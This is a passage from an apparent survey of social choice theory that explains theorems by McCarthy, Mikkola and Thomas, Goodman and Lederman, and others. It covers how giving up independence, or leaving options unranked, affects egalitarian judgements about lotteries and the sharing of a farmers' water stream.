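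## Theorems that give up independence and still ignore equality, from 2017

Anyone who prefers T to S purely for its equal chances has to give up independence, but giving it up isn't enough to make equality matter. People who violate independence as in Allais's example may still see no value in a fair toss. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove a much more general result in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020), which they had circulated in a working paper by 2017. They assume no form of independence, for individuals or for society, and still conclude that S, T and J are equally good.

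### Three axioms

The theorems start with a single ranking of *personal prospects* that applies to everyone. A personal prospect gives the probability of each level of well-being one person might have. The ranking must be transitive, but it can violate independence and leave some prospects unranked. A von Neumann-Morgenstern scale exists only for people who obey independence, so the numbers here represent how well off people are.

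A shared ranking is a strong assumption if people differ in their attitudes to risk. McCarthy and colleagues suggest several ways to understand it: as the preferences that fully informed and rational people would have, as a planner's judgement, as a social consensus, or as the facts about what is good for people. Three axioms then connect it to society's ranking:

- *Anteriority*: if each person has exactly the same chances of each level of wellbeing under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
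- *Reduction to Prospects*: if two lotteries both guarantee that everyone ends up equally well off, society ranks them as one person would rank the prospects they offer.
- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: if people swap positions throughout one branch of a lottery, the lottery remains equally good.

S is the same as a coin toss with (1, 0) on both sides. Swapping the two people's positions on tails turns S into T, so S and T are equally good by Two-Stage Anonymity. Under both T and J, each person has an even chance of 1 or 0, so T and J are equally good by Anteriority. Neither comparison uses independence.

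Anteriority is weaker than the indifference form of ex ante Pareto, which applies whenever people find their prospects equally good, even if the probabilities differ. Two-Stage Anonymity follows from ordinary anonymity and independence, but someone can accept it and reject independence. McCarthy and colleagues prefer to defend Two-Stage Anonymity by considering how things look after the event with people's names removed. S and T are the same from that standpoint, because each is certain to leave one person with 1 and the other with 0.

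### Society as one person's prospect

Their theorem is that for any ranking of personal prospects, exactly one social ranking satisfies the three axioms. Society ranks lotteries by the prospect of someone who has an equal chance of being each of its members. The proof for two people takes three steps, shown here with the farmers' stream:

1. Treat (10, 0) for certain as a coin toss with (10, 0) on both sides, and swap the farmers on tails. By Two-Stage Anonymity, (10, 0) is as good as M.
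2. Under M, each farmer has an even chance of 10 and of 0. Each would have the same chances under a toss that gives both of them 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so by Anteriority that toss is as good as M.
3. In the new toss the farmers always end up equal. By Reduction to Prospects, society ranks it as one farmer would rank an even chance of 10 or nothing.

So (10, 0) is better than (4, 4) exactly when a single farmer would rather have an even chance of 10 than 4 for certain. Harsanyi's impartial observer would judge the same way, but McCarthy and colleagues derive this result without assuming the observer. If the farmers prefer the toss to the split, society must also prefer giving the whole stream to one of them over splitting it. Epstein and Segal's society violates Two-Stage Anonymity because it prefers the split to (10, 0) and the toss to the split.

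Society may still look egalitarian when outcomes are certain. Suppose people are cautious and weight each unit of a prospect by the square of their chance of getting at least that much. An even chance of 10 or nothing is then worth a quarter of 10, since (1/2)² = 1/4. With two people, society then scores certain outcomes by (3 × lower + higher)/4, the Gini formula that egalitarians use.

| | Prospect of someone equally likely to be either person | Average value | Value to a cautious person |
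|---|---|---|---|
| S, T and J | Even chance of 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (10, 0) for certain, and M | Even chance of 10 or 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| E | 4 for certain | 4 | 4 |

The cautious society splits the water, but only because each farmer would refuse the toss. An ex post egalitarian with the same Gini formula prefers J to T, while this society scores both at 0.25. McCarthy and colleagues prove that their axioms are compatible with every ranking of riskless outcomes that satisfies anonymity, including one that depends only on how the worst-off person fares. They conclude that an egalitarian is someone who prefers J to T or T to S. This is a good test, because we can't tell from choices among riskless outcomes whether someone cares about gaps between people or is merely cautious on everyone's behalf.

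In the working paper, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) suggest that many judgements that seem egalitarian may really express attitudes to personal risk that violate independence. The published version gives a reason to doubt this. If the attitudes to risk that best fit experiments also governed social choices, a large society would favour some transfers from fairly well-off people to people even better off, and hardly anyone supports that.

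### Independence comes back

Giving up independence has a drawback even for someone who doesn't care about equality. Suppose 100 people all have the preferences in Allais's example. Of these, 66 will get nothing whatever happens, and society can give the other 34 either £2,400 each for certain or a 33 in 34 chance each of £2,500. All 34 prefer the certain sum. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 has a 34% chance of £2,400 under the first policy and a 33% chance of £2,500 under the second, and people with these preferences choose the second. A society that follows this choice imposes the gamble on 34 people who don't want it, without benefiting anyone else.

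This violates ex ante Pareto, and McCarthy and colleagues show that the violation is unavoidable. If their axioms apply to populations of every size, society respects Pareto exactly when the ranking of personal prospects obeys independence, at least for probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. If people can always compare prospects, this leads back to adding up expected utilities. A utilitarian who accepts Pareto and Two-Stage Anonymity can therefore derive independence instead of assuming it.

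The cautious society also violates statewise dominance, as an example adapted from theirs shows. By the Gini formula, (1, 5) and (0, 8) are both as good as 2 each. If a coin toss decides between them, someone who might be either person has a quarter chance each of 0, 1, 5 and 8, and a cautious person values that at only 1.75. Society would therefore rather have 1.8 each for certain, although that is worse than either result of the toss. The ex ante egalitarian who accepts a slow toss violates dominance in the opposite way, by choosing a gamble whose every result is worse than the certain alternative. McCarthy and colleagues prove that if the ranking of personal prospects is complete and continuous, and society always prefers a lottery with better chances of good outcomes, then everyone obeys expected utility theory and society ranks lotteries by Harsanyi's sum.

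So someone who rejects independence because of Allais's example and accepts these three axioms must also give up Pareto and dominance, without gaining any concern for equality.

### Averaging outcomes instead of mixing lotteries

Goodman and Lederman reach a similar conclusion without lotteries. Their axiom of *Quasi-Independence* resembles independence but averages each person's utilities directly. If one outcome is at least as good as another, it remains so after we average both with the same third outcome in the same proportion. They combine this axiom with strict Pareto for certain outcomes and with *Permutation Invariance*, which requires only that the ranking of two outcomes stays the same when people swap positions in the same way in both.

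Suppose that (4, 4) is at least as good as (10, 0). The argument then runs as follows:

1. By Permutation Invariance, (4, 4) is also at least as good as (0, 10).
2. Average both sides of the first comparison with (4, 4). So (4, 4) is at least as good as (7, 2).
3. Average both sides of the second comparison with (10, 0). So (7, 2) is at least as good as (5, 5).
4. Therefore (4, 4) is at least as good as (5, 5), which Pareto rules out, because both farmers have more in (5, 5).

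The general version averages an outcome over every way of rearranging the people it affects, so that everyone ends up with the average. If two outcomes differ for only finitely many people, the one with the smaller total is never at least as good as the other.

An egalitarian will object to the third step. Averaging (4, 4) with (10, 0) gives (7, 2), which is more unequal and has a smaller total than (5, 5), the average of (0, 10) and (10, 0). Saito avoided this problem by applying independence only when the third outcome gives everyone the same amount.

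Goodman and Lederman support Quasi-Independence by deriving it from two axioms about lotteries:

- *Weak Independence*: if one outcome is at least as good as another, then a lottery with the first in one branch is at least as good as a lottery with the second in that branch, provided that everything else is the same.
- *Ex Ante Indifference*: if everyone has the same expected utility under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.

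In the third step, Weak Independence implies that a toss between (4, 4) and (10, 0) is at least as good as M, the toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0). By Ex Ante Indifference, the first toss is as good as (7, 2) for certain, and M is as good as (5, 5) for certain.

Diamond's example challenges Weak Independence. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, the axiom makes S and T equally good. An ex ante egalitarian rejects this but accepts Ex Ante Indifference, and so agrees that T is as good as half a unit each for certain. Myerson's example challenges Ex Ante Indifference, which makes M as good as (5, 5). An ex post egalitarian denies this because M always leaves one farmer with nothing, but accepts Weak Independence, which makes E better than M. The two kinds of egalitarian therefore have different reasons to reject Quasi-Independence.

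### Infinitely many people

Goodman and Lederman developed the axiom for infinite populations, where Pareto and Permutation Invariance already make a complete ranking impossible. Suppose one infinite group has 1 in the first outcome, a separate infinite group has 1 in the second, and everyone else has 0. Neither outcome can be better, since swapping the groups would reverse the verdict. They can't be equally good either. If they were, taking the 1 away from one member of the first group would make the first outcome worse than the second. But the group left with 1 would still be infinite, so the swapping argument would rule that out too.

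Their theorem identifies the most complete ranking that remains possible when each outcome contains only finitely many different utility levels. To compare two outcomes, we subtract each person's utility in the first from their utility in the second and add up the differences. The second outcome is at least as good as the first if the total is zero or more, possibly infinite, in whatever order we add the differences. If a ranking satisfies Pareto, Permutation Invariance and Quasi-Independence, this rule makes every comparison that the ranking makes.

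Goodman and Lederman also show that the theorem needs Quasi-Independence. Suppose that in one outcome infinitely many people have 2 and infinitely many others have 0, while in another the first group has 0 and the second has 1. The gains and losses are both infinite, so the sum rule doesn't rank the outcomes. Without Quasi-Independence, society could judge the first at least as good, since each winner gains 2 and each loser loses only 1. The rule they give for such cases also allows comparisons that violate Pareto, but their argument needs only this judgment. Adding it to the sum rule, along with its mirror images and whatever follows from them, violates neither of the other axioms.

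It is an open question whether egalitarians can have a theorem of this kind. Goodman and Lederman suggest starting with an egalitarian ranking of outcomes that differ for finitely many people and looking for the most complete way to extend it. Some other axiom would have to replace Quasi-Independence.

### Leaving options unranked

The farmers' argument shows that (4, 4) can't be at least as good as (10, 0), but it doesn't show that (10, 0) is better, because society might leave the two unranked. An egalitarian might hope to use this possibility to avoid ranking (10, 0) above (4, 4).

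Economists describe an undecided person by a set of utility functions. The person ranks p at least as high as q only if p has at least as high an expected value under every function in the set. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) report in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem to such people in 2015. Under the Pareto principle, society also has a set of functions, each a weighted sum of the individuals' functions. The 2015 theorem keeps independence and gives up only completeness.

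Suppose society is unsure how to weigh the two people and considers every ratio of weights from 2:1 to 1:2. The table gives the scores at the two extremes.

| | Weights 2 and 1 | Weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 1 |
| T | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| J | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (10, 0) for certain | 20 | 10 |
| E | 12 | 12 |
| M | 15 | 15 |

This society doesn't have to call S and T equally good, or to prefer (10, 0) to (4, 4). But T and J still tie, and M is still better than E. A fair toss is never better than both of its prizes, because its score is halfway between theirs. The gap therefore lets society withhold judgement, but it doesn't let society favour equality. A society that can't rank S and T has no objection to an official who chooses S.

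Kurata and Nakamura add a principle that creates a further problem for ex post egalitarians. Under *Pareto\**, if nobody thinks p is at least as good as q, society must not think so either. Suppose neither farmer is sure whether the whole stream would be worth 10 or only 7. A fair coin toss for it is then worth between 3.5 and 5 to each farmer, and splitting the water is worth 4, so neither can rank the two options. Under Pareto\*, society may not judge splitting the water to be at least as good as the toss, even though neither farmer prefers the toss, whereas Myerson's example required both to prefer it.

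Kurata and Nakamura prove that the principle holds exactly when every combination of individuals' utility functions has a weighted sum in society's set, provided everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way without hesitation. By contrast, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's result allows society to discard combinations. If everyone is undecided in the same way, a society that accepts both Pareto principles must be undecided in that way too.

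Pareto\* conflicts with anonymity. Suppose nobody can say whether a musician's life or a doctor's is better, and two people will have one each. If they swap lives, neither can compare the two arrangements, so under Pareto\* society can't rank either arrangement as at least as good as the other. But anonymity implies that they are equally good. McCarthy and colleagues discuss the same kind of case, and restrict their own Pareto principle for undecided people so that it applies only when everyone affected faces equally good prospects. The undecided farmers meet this condition, since E offers them the same prospect as each other, and so does M. The restricted principle therefore still counts against an egalitarian who insists on splitting the water.

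### Which axiom each view rejects

Of the criteria from the earlier debates, only Harsanyi's satisfies all three of McCarthy and colleagues' axioms. The utilities in this table are again von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so individuals rank their prospects by expected utility.

| Criterion | Anteriority | Reduction to Prospects | Two-Stage Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
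| Minimum of expected utilities | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |
| Expected minimum | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Average of those two minimums | Violates | Satisfies | Violates |
| Expected sum of square roots | Satisfies | Violates | Satisfies |

The last row is expected prioritarianism, which forbids the farmers a gamble that they would win or lose together.

Diamond's reason for rejecting independence applies unchanged to Two-Stage Anonymity. Swapping the two people's positions on tails gives the second person a chance they didn't have before, which is why Diamond thinks T is better. The defence of the axiom assumes that a past chance no longer matters. Someone who doubts this will find Two-Stage Anonymity no more persuasive than independence, although it is much weaker.

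Broome's reply is also still available, because McCarthy and colleagues let a person's level of wellbeing include everything relevant to how their life goes. If being passed over without a toss is worse than losing a fair one, swapping positions in S produces a lottery in which chance decides which of the two an official will pass over, rather than T. Broome can agree that this lottery is no better than S.

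Ex post egalitarians reject Anteriority for the same reason they reject ex ante Pareto, because both consider each person's prospects separately. Preferring J to T overrules nobody, but the same view can also favor an option that gives everyone a worse prospect. Suppose J gives each person only 0.9 on heads. The expected minimum is then 0.45 for J and 0 for T, so J still ranks higher, although both people have a better prospect under T. Any ex post egalitarian who prefers J to T and has a continuous ranking must accept some sacrifice of this kind. Weakening ex ante Pareto to Anteriority therefore gives them no new reason to change their minds and no protection from Myerson's objection.

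One argument against Anteriority has nothing to do with equality. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, concludes that the axiom must be rejected because it conflicts with the principle that better chances of better outcomes make a prospect better. The main case involves people who may never exist, but a simpler one needs only Ann and Bob. Under the first prospect, they always fare equally well, getting 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. Under the second, one of them, chosen by a fair coin, gets 4 with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, and so on, while the other always gets 2. Each person has the same chances under both prospects, so by Anteriority the prospects are equally good.

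The totals are 4, 8, 16 and so on under the first prospect, and 6, 10, 18 and so on, with the same probabilities, under the second. A utilitarian who ranks outcomes by their totals, and who prefers better chances of better outcomes, must therefore prefer the second. Goodsell presents this as a problem even for people who would apply Anteriority only to a fixed population. Ann's and Bob's expected utilities are both infinite, so the case requires that there be no limit to how well a life can go. It therefore doesn't affect S, T, J or the farmers' stream. It wouldn't help an ex post egalitarian much anyway, because the second prospect always leaves one person worse off than the other.
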